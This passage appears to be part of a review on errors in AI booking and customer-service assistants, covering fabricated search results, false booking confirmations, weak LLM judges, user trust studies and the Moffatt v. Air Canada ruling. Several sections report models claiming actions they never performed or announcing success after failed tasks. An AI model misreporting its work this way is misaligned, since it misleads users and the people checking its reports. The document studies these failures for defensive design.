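Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues describe the published averages as shares of failure turns, but the figures for each condition produce those averages only if valid results, at 0%, are included. Across the three real failure conditions, the plain prompt led to fabrication in about 41% of MultiWOZ turns and the guided prompt in about 20%. On the Schema-Guided data, the rates were about 28% and 16%. The relative improvement is the same, but these fabrication rates are a third higher than the published averages.

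Wrong-domain results were the hardest case with the plain prompt. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues suggest that models take words from the wrong result instead of detecting the mismatch. With the guided prompt, fabrication was most common when there was no match.

The models also differed widely. These are the published MultiWOZ averages, which include the valid results:

| Model | Plain | Honesty | Guided |
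|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 21.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-2 | 12.5% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3 | 28.5% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Mistral | 30.8% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Phi-3 | 44.5% | 31.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 28.7% | 21.8% | 13.2% |

Phi-3 did worse with the detailed instructions than with the simple request for honesty. On the Schema-Guided data, it also did worse with the detailed instructions (37.0%) than with no special instructions (32.2%). Developers should therefore test a recovery prompt on the model they plan to use it with.

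Less fabrication does not always make a reply more useful. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues also calculated a friction score, which adds two points for a fabrication and one for a "silent failure", presumably a reply that neither invents a result nor admits the problem. For Gemma-2 on MultiWOZ, the guided prompt nearly halved fabrication but raised the friction score from 0.29 to 0.41, so silent failures must have become much more common.

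### What the pattern matching could detect

A program counted the fabrications by searching the replies for certain word patterns. This works best for obvious inventions, such as an offer of a restaurant when the search found none. It is much less suited to detecting altered values, because a reply that offers a table at 20:00 when the record lists 19:30 looks like any other offer. The 0% fabrication rate for valid results therefore means that the program detected no invented results, but the models may still have changed times, prices or addresses.

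The program may also have raised false alarms. Nine people judged 60 replies to database failures and marked any that falsely claimed a booking, a confirmation or a specific database result. A majority marked six replies, four from the plain prompt, two from the honesty prompt and none from the guided prompt, which supports the ranking of the three. The percentages imply that 19 of the 60 replies concerned searches with no match, and none of these was among the six. If a quarter of such replies were fabricated, as the program's counts suggest, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 19 would be only about 0.4%. The program's rates for searches with no match are probably too high, so these searches may not be the hardest case for the guided prompt after all.

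The experiment covered only the opening turn, before any booking, and the models are small and no longer recent. Still, the 16–20% that remains with the guided prompt is too high for a developer to rely on a prompt alone. Ordinary code can handle two of the three failures without the model, by sending a fixed apology when the status field shows an error or an empty result. A wrong-domain result is harder to handle this way because its status may still be success.

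### Choosing from permitted replies

Some designs keep the language model but limit what it can write. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DuIVRS-2*, describe a telephone system at Baidu Maps that calls businesses to check details such as their name, address and opening hours. Its predecessor followed fixed rules, with a set of prepared questions and a diagram of which question could follow which answer. The new system reuses that structure:

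1. A program looks up which replies the diagram permits at this point in the call.
2. The model receives the conversation and a lettered list of these replies.
3. It writes a short interpretation of the last answer, such as that the person has confirmed the shop's name.
4. It selects a letter, and the system reads out the corresponding reply.

The model has fewer than two billion parameters and responds in about 130 milliseconds, fast enough for a telephone call. If it selects a letter that isn't on the list, the system repeats its last valid reply up to three times and then returns to the original question.

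Zhang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 0% for their system, compared with 1.30% for a model that writes its own questions and 2.08% for one that selects a letter without first interpreting the answer. But they define hallucination differently for the two kinds of model. For models that select a letter, it is a choice outside the list, such as D when the options are A to C. For the model that writes freely, it is a question that doesn't follow from the conversation or that contains invented details. The 0% shows that the system always chose a permitted reply, though that reply could still be wrong.

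The system often chose wrongly. Annotators judged 81.6% of its replies correct on a sample that reflected ordinary calls, and 77.2% on average when the tests included rarer and more complicated answers. Restricting the choice still improved accuracy. Before several rounds of further training, the selecting model averaged 68.4%, compared with 60.8% for the model that wrote freely. Removing the interpretation step had a larger effect, lowering the average to 39.0%.

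In a two-month live test with about 3,000 calls a day, the system obtained the information it asked for 83.9% of the time, compared with 79.9% for its predecessor and 89.6% for human callers. The paper gives the system's capacity as 0.4 million calls a day.

This system mostly asks questions, so it has few facts to misreport. A booking assistant would need permitted replies with gaps for names and times, and a program could fill those gaps from the record. This would resemble the older templates, with the language model choosing among them, and would be less flexible than a grammar built for each reply.

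### Comparing the reply with the tool log

Another option is to let the model write freely and check its reply against the record of tool calls, as the critic from Hamad and colleagues does. Three of its eight error types concern what the user is told. Hamad and colleagues illustrate them with a bus booking from Vancouver to Seattle:

| Error | What the system did | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
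| Confirmation without a call | Nothing | The ticket has been booked |
| Invented search result | Nothing | Three buses, the first at 6:00 for $20 |
| Misread result | Booked the ticket and received the booking number 12345 | The booking failed |

The third example shows that a reply can also misreport a success as a failure. Checking whether the tool log supports a reply requires a reliable log and a way to identify what the reply claims, but not a dialogue act.

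These three errors seem easier to learn than most of the others. With only 22 training examples per error type, the critic recognised them fairly well but missed about half of the cases in which the assistant called the wrong tool or delayed a call. Hamad and colleagues caution that the critic may have relied on superficial clues in the artificial errors.

Corrections can also introduce errors. In the human review of Claude 3 Sonnet's replies, the critic's feedback helped in just over half of the judged cases, but in 6.7% the revision made a correct reply wrong. The feedback made no useful difference in 28.9% of cases, and the critic missed an error in 11.1%. When the assistant reviewed its own replies instead, it corrected an error in 13.5% of cases and missed one in 27.0%.

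### Correct labels, wrong wording

Writing a structured label before each reply makes checking easier, but it does not ensure that the reply matches the label. For example, Stacey, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate *LUCID*, a dataset of 4,277 conversations. One model played the user, and another labelled each request as a short piece of code. A simulated service responded to the code, for instance by reporting that it still needed the user's confirmation. A further model call then produced the reply.

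Stacey and colleagues checked the labels strictly. They generated each label three times and abandoned the conversation if the versions differed, then had another model label the request again with access to the user's instructions. They did not check the replies in this way. One of them then reviewed 200 finished conversations:

| Problem | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | 1% |
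| Reply doesn't follow the label | 1% |
| Reply implies that an action is complete before the user has confirmed it | 4.5% |

The most common wording problem is announcing an action too early, which slot checks rarely catch. Stacey and colleagues had already removed 79 conversations in which an action never took place although the user had not cancelled it, so the unfiltered rate was probably higher. They note that the premature wording had no further effect on these conversations. An assistant trained on the data could still learn to announce actions too early.

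### How often frontier models misreport results

An assistant can fail a customer-service test by doing the wrong thing or by giving a false account of what it did or found. An assistant that cancels the wrong flight and truthfully reports the cancellation makes only the first mistake. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of failure, in which every sentence is true but the conversation skips a required step or pursues the wrong goal. These failures can overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant announces "Your viewing is booked!" before asking which apartment the user wants to see. This skips a step, and the sentence is also false unless the system really has booked a viewing.

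Cao and colleagues scored several of these errors separately on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant uses tools to serve a simulated customer. They ran each task four times. The table shows the share of conversations without the error in question, with retail first and airline second:

| Requirement | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports returned data accurately | 97%, 99% | 91%, 91% | 59%, 45% |
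| Claims only actions it performed | 99%, 93% | 97%, 96% | 93%, 79% |
| States the company's rules correctly | 83%, 88% | 80%, 81% | 66%, 49% |
| Follows the rules in its actions | 91%, 84% | 73%, 77% | 50%, 36% |
| Completes the task | 79%, 60% | 61%, 48% | 68%, 40% |

GPT-5 misreported returned data in only 1–3% of conversations, far less often than it failed the task. Its main errors were failing to follow the company's rules and, in the airline test, promising actions that it then didn't perform. Mistral-Large-3 misreported data in about half of its conversations, inventing flight details and miscalculating refunds. Many of these errors occurred in conversations that ended with the database in the correct state, so a test that checks only the database would have passed those conversations.

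These scores may be too favourable. GPT-5 judged the conversations, including its own. Cao and colleagues checked a sample of 150 findings by hand and confirmed 89%, but this measures false alarms, not how many errors GPT-5 missed.

Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that judges can miss a great deal. The study used 9,876 conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 1,730 failed conversations, 616 (36%, or about 6% of all conversations) ended with a claim that the task was complete. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often explained in its reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

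Some of the 36% may be cases where the assistant took a wrong action but reported it truthfully. Advani counted a case when the final database state was wrong and the closing message contained wording such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled", so an assistant that cancelled the wrong reservation and accurately said which one it had cancelled would also count.

Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tried to tell these false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65, even with a full description of the task, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to take confident wording as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83. When each method could flag a tenth of the conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best language model found 13%, though half of the classifier's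 flags were false alarms.

Requiring judges to cite evidence might help. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), which tests the language models inside voice agents, has its judges name the message or tool event behind each finding and uses ordinary code to check the tool calls.

Tests of complete products also reveal false claims. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) made 3,300 calls about payment cards to eleven commercial voice agents. The agents completed between 43% and 71% of the tasks, and at least 27 calls (0.8%) contained an explicit mismatch between what the agent claimed and what it did. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that reported a completed flight booking without verifying the confirmation. It had also added both flights to the user's calendar as "confirmed". In an example from *GAUGE* (2026), the assistant reported that "both modifications" to a customer's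 T-shirt orders were complete, but one pending order had not changed.

### Wrong actions by the newest models

The tests of more recent models mostly measure actions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran business tasks 20 times each and checked the resulting state of the system:

| Model | Failed retail attempts | Failed travel attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.3% | 44.1% |
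| Kimi-K3 | 17.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.7% | 31.9% |

These figures can't serve as hallucination rates, because no failure category isolates replies that misreported a correct result. Across 15 models, 74% of the retail failures were errors in using tools, and another 10% were wrong changes to the system's data. The rest were missing actions and requests the assistant left incomplete.

A model can also act wrongly when the database result is accurate but incomplete. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong customer's account when several customers matched a search and the tool returned only the first. When the tool returned every match, the errors disappeared. Comparing the reply with the returned record would not have caught these errors, because the reply could match the record and still concern the wrong customer.

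## What the errors do to people who book and ask

A wrong time in a reply does harm only when someone acts on it. One voice-assistant user asked when a nearby Taco Bell closed, was told 1 am, drove there and found that it had closed at 11:30 pm. The example is one of 199 failures that Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected for *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*. It is unclear from the user's account whether the stored hours were out of date or the assistant changed them when relaying them, but the trip was wasted in either case.

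Errors in a restaurant booking reach the diner in different ways. These cases are constructed, using the table for four at Taberna:

| Error in the reply | What the diner does | When the error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| 20:30 in place of 19:30 | Arrives an hour late | At the restaurant, which may have given the table away |
| Deposit of £10 per person worded as "£10" | Budgets for £10 | When the restaurant charges £40 |
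| Deposit left out | Accepts a booking they might have refused | When the restaurant charges £40 |
| Booking announced but never made | Stops looking for a table | At the door |
| Successful booking reported as failed | Books somewhere else as well | When Taberna charges for the empty table |

Falsely announcing a booking is probably the worst of these errors, because the diner then has no reason to keep looking while other restaurants still have tables. The harm from an omission depends on what is missing. A restaurant can usually find a booking by name if the diner has no reference number, but a diner who was never told about a deposit cannot decide whether to pay it.

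### When the user corrects a record that was right

Many systems ask the user to confirm a detail before they book. If the generator words the question wrongly, the user's answer can spoil a correct record. In this constructed example, the generator makes the only wording mistake, in step 3:

1. The user asks for a table at half past seven, and the state tracker records 19:30.
2. The policy decides to check the time and chooses `confirm(time=19:30)`.
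3. The generator turns this into "You'd like the table at 20:30, is that right?"
4. The user answers, "No, an hour earlier."
5. The tracker takes an hour off the recorded time and stores 18:30.
6. The system books a table for 18:30.

The user wanted 19:30 and now believes the system has it. Other answers lead to other results, depending on whether the tracker interprets them against its own record or against the sentence the user saw:

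| User's answer | Interpreted against the record (19:30) | Interpreted against the sentence (20:30) |
|---|---|---|
| "No, 19:30." | 19:30 | 19:30 |
| "No, an hour earlier." | 18:30 | 19:30 |
| "No." | Rejects 19:30, the right time | Rejects 20:30 |
| "Yes." | Keeps 19:30, but the user may now expect 20:30 | Changes the time to 20:30 |

Only an answer that states the time in full is safe with both kinds of tracker. A tracker that takes both the earlier state and the conversation as input, like the one in the classic chain, could behave like either kind.

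The bare "No" is a problem for systems that keep a confidence score for each value. *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) presents a method for updating this score after the user responds to a confirmation. The update makes sense only if the user heard the value the system meant to check. Here, the system would count the user's "No" to 20:30 as evidence against 19:30.

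This error is also hard to trace, because a log of states and dialogue acts would show a correct time, a correct confirmation act and then a user who apparently changed their mind. A developer would have to read the generated sentence to find the cause.

### Why users seldom notice

A diner who asked for a table at 19:30 can check the time in the reply against their own request, but they have nothing to check a price, an address or an arrival time against when that information is only in the database. A wrong value also reads as smoothly as a right one.

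Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, planted factual errors in answers to ten questions. One faulty answer recommended a Spanish region for its Malbec, a wine the region doesn't produce. The 96 crowdworkers each rated ten answers, some of them faulty, and Łajewska and colleagues concluded that users could not recognise the errors. But the errors did have a statistically significant effect on ratings of factual correctness (p = 0.014), although the paper lists no effect size for it and its text describes the result as not significant. Neither the errors nor a missing or invalid source had a significant effect on the workers' confidence in the answers or their satisfaction with them.

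The errors were isolated and meant to be easy to detect, so real ones may be harder to find. But the workers were judging answers to someone else's questions, and people about to spend their own money might take more care.

Shopping is closer to booking. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 90 people choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a tool built on GPT-3.5. For one car in the last pair, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the figure with them down. This error resembles a generator putting a value in the wrong slot, because the number is real but belongs to something else. People using the tool relied too much on the wrong figure. They also finished faster and were more satisfied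 than the search engine users, so satisfaction scores would not have revealed the problem.

In a second experiment, highlighting doubtful values in colour made people substantially more likely to spot errors. Highlighting could help where a language model answers without a dialogue act. If a system can detect that the time in a sentence doesn't match the dialogue act, it should correct the time instead of highlighting it.

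Some people check a chatbot's answers more than others. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people working with a chatbot that gave planted misinformation. One task, planning a trip to Copenhagen, included 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. Participants who kept more of the false details typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. Those who kept fewer copied less and sometimes revised the text after pasting it. Participants could use a search engine, but a 15-minute limit and instructions to use the chatbot may have discouraged checking. Questioning the chatbot didn't help, because the researchers had instructed it to defend the false details with plausible reasons.

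Doubting bad advice does not always stop people from following it either. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of cybersecurity advice from a deliberately bad chatbot, some participants questioned the instructions for setting up a firewall and followed them anyway.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. A diner who suspects that 20:30 is wrong is sceptical, one who telephones the restaurant is verifying, and one who turns up at 20:30 is relying on the reply. Verification can fail, for instance if the diner asks the same assistant again and it repeats the mistake. All 18 studies in the review examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. The review found few direct studies of assistants that companies provide to customers,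 so the evidence on booking assistants is mostly indirect.

### Effects on task success

Users can sometimes recover from a bad reply by asking again, so measuring the damage requires whole conversations. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, assembled 16 systems for MultiWOZ tasks and ran each with simulated users on 1,000 user goals. Two of the systems differed only in the generator. One retrieved a dataset sentence that fitted the dialogue act, and the other used SC-LSTM, the network with a gate for each slot.

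A conversation succeeded if, within 20 turns, the system supplied everything the user asked for and offered something that met all the requirements.

| Measure | Retrieved sentences | SC-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Successful conversations | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| Offers that met the user's requirements | 90.5% | 51.4% |
| Average number of turns | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| BLEU (similarity to human-written replies) | 33.1 | 51.6 |
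| Slot error rate | Not given | 3.10% |

SC-LSTM's sentences resembled the human-written replies more closely, but its conversations took twice as long and failed far more often. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that a low slot error rate may matter more than a high BLEU score. The comparison is good evidence against choosing a generator by BLEU. It is weaker evidence about slot errors, because the paper gives no slot error rate for the retrieved sentences.

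A rough calculation suggests that slot errors explain only part of the gap. If a conversation has seven replies with two slots each, and each slot has a 3.1% chance of an error, about 36% of conversations will contain at least one error. Even if all of those conversations failed, that would not fully explain the success rate with SC-LSTM, which was 47% lower in relative terms.

The simulated user may account for some of the rest, because its own language-understanding component can misread a correct sentence. *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System* (Lin, Huang et al., 2021) notes that a system cannot finish the task when this happens. A simulator trained on the dataset can probably interpret sentences taken directly from it more easily than SC-LSTM's own wordings.

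The gap widened when a task involved more than one service, such as a train and a restaurant. These success rates come from separate tests with 100 goals each:

| Services in the task | Retrieved sentences | SC-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| One | 87% | 62% |
| Two | 78% | 14% |
| Three | 69% | 13% |

Longer tasks give a generator more chances to disrupt the conversation. But weighting these rates by the mix of tasks in the main test gives SC-LSTM a rate of about 30% rather than 43%, so the exact size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

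Takanobu and colleagues also had people use five of the systems. Success with retrieved sentences fell from 80.9% to 62%. They did not test the SC-LSTM system with people, so the experiment does not show how much its errors would have hurt real users. Lin and colleagues later kept a template generator fixed and improved the language understanding and the policy. Success rose by 12 percentage points with simulated users and 16 with people. They identified language understanding as the bottleneck, so once the generator is reliable, most of the remaining failures start elsewhere.

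### Trust after a failure

Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 12 voice-assistant users and surveyed 268. Each survey participant considered 12 kinds of failure and rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence that the assistant was capable, that its design served its users, and that it would not cause them harm.

The category closest to a verbalisation error is "incorrect action", in which the assistant seems to understand the request but gives incorrect information. The Taco Bell case belongs here. A wrong time or price would fit, and so would a false announcement of a booking. Most of the other categories concern listening to or interpreting the user. The table compares four of them:

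| Failure | Capable | Designed to serve users |
|---|---|---|
| Gives incorrect information | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Misunderstands the request | 42.4 | 52.9 |
| Picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Keeps listening after the request has ended | 38.5 | 47.0 |

Incorrect information had an about average effect on these two ratings, but it reduced people's belief that the assistant would not cause harm to an average of 53.6, the lowest of all 12 failures. People forgave ambiguity most readily and tended to blame themselves for it.

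Trust often recovered through use. After a failure, interviewees commonly avoided that task for a while, kept using the assistant for simple things such as music, and then tried again. Others tried the same kind of task with different content, such as shopping for groceries after a failed search for a sweater. Trust was lower when the stakes were higher. After the failures, participants' average trust in the assistant was 3.29 out of 5 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a colleague and 1.56 for transferring money. For a booking that requires a deposit, trust would probably be closer to the level for transferring money than to the level for playing a song.

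The survey used imagined failures, and all the participants were regular users, who may be more forgiving than others. Reactions to chatbots also vary widely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known about hallucinations until that study showed them an example.

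An error can reduce trust only if the user discovers it. In the firewall study, participants who doubted the bad advice but followed it reported more trust than those who ran into an obvious error in the instructions. A company that judges its assistant by customers' trust could therefore overlook errors that customers haven't discovered.

### Repeating back what the system understood

One defence is for the system to repeat the important details so that the user can object. In the calendar example from Fang and colleagues, a confirmation that names Tara Smith lets the user notice that the system misheard "Sarah Smith".

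Repeating the booking details makes confirmations longer. Fang and colleagues point out that so much detail would often be excessive between people, breaking the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. They consider it justified for a system that makes mistakes, because it builds trust when the system has understood and lets the user correct it when it hasn't. For Taberna, "It's booked" takes two words, while a sentence with the name, day, time, party size and reference takes 14. The difference hardly matters on a screen, but on the telephone it adds several seconds to each confirmation.

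Designers can save some of this time. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers of speech systems, distinguishes two methods. In explicit confirmation, the system reads back the order and requires a yes or no. In implicit confirmation, it includes the detail in its next question, as in asking for "the size of your peppermint latte", and moves on unless the user objects. Implicit confirmation is faster, but the user has to interrupt to correct an error. Explicit confirmation seems better for a non-refundable deposit, where missing an error is worse than losing a few seconds.

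Repeating details back works only if the generator repeats them accurately, and each extra slot is another chance for a mistake. A faulty confirmation can also lead the user to make a correct record wrong, as in the 18:30 booking.

A generator error can hide an earlier mistake. If the user types "Sarah Smith" but the calendar tool selects Tara, a language model that writes from the conversation may well put "Sarah" in the confirmation, and the user will approve a meeting with the wrong person. Fang and colleagues note that a language model can assign low probability to a true sentence precisely when the sentence reflects a misunderstanding. The system should therefore take any values it repeats to the user from the tool's record, using placeholders or a grammar built for that reply.

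### Written confirmations drawn from the record

The most direct way to do this is to leave the language model out. After the booking service returns a reference, an ordinary program can fill in a fixed form and show it on the screen or send it by email:

```
Status:     Booked
Restaurant: Taberna
Time:       Friday, 19:30
People:     4
Deposit:    £10 per person, £40 in total
Reference:  K7Q2
```

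If the assistant's message wrongly gives 20:30, the form shows a different time, and no form arrives if the assistant announces a booking that doesn't exist. Users will notice a missing form only if they expect one, so before making the booking, the assistant should tell them that a form will follow. The form should also include a note that it takes precedence over the chat.

A diner who first learns about the deposit from the final form has already committed to it, so the program should show the form's fields before the user agrees. Letting the user edit the time field directly would also prevent the confusion over "an hour earlier", because the user would see and change the record.

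A form generated from the record repeats any errors in it. It would list Tara Smith as the guest, and the user would still have to notice the mistake.

Many assistants instead show a general notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence for such notices weak and mixed. In one trial they review, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also helped people detect errors. For a booking assistant, "Check the time and deposit below" beside the form is therefore likely to work better than a general warning, although none of the studies reviewed tested this on restaurant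 bookings.

### Who bears the loss

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a well-known ruling on misinformation from a company's chatbot. It concerns a misdescribed refund policy, not a dialogue act that a generator worded incorrectly. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the cause of the error is unknown.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and an Air Canada representative admitted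 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt's claim amounted to negligent misrepresentation. For such a claim to succeed, the company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement negligently, the customer must reasonably have relied on it, and the reliance must have caused a loss. The tribunal found that all five conditions were met. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

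The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. The individual amounts in the decision give a difference of $670.88, which is $20 more than the damages awarded, because two of the decision's sums are each off by $10.

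The same reasoning could apply to a wrong fare or departure time that a generator introduced, since the customer sees only the company's statement. A correct written confirmation might weaken the customer's claim, because relying on the chat would then be less reasonable. The tribunal rejected a similar argument about the linked page, but a confirmation that lists the customer's own booking is harder to overlook than a general policy page.

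The ruling is a limited guide to other cases. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. The tribunal also never decided whether contract terms could shift the loss to the customer, because Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but did not submit the relevant ones.

Customers, unlike lawyers filing court documents, have no professional duty to check what an AI system tells them. Blanchard and colleagues describe courts in several jurisdictions that sanctioned lawyers for filing citations fabricated by AI tools, treating the errors as the lawyers' own failure to verify.

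Even a successful claim takes effort. Moffatt spent months writing to the airline, and the decision came 15 months after the flights. A diner who arrives at Taberna an hour late and finds the table gone loses an evening, though perhaps no money, and will usually get no compensation.
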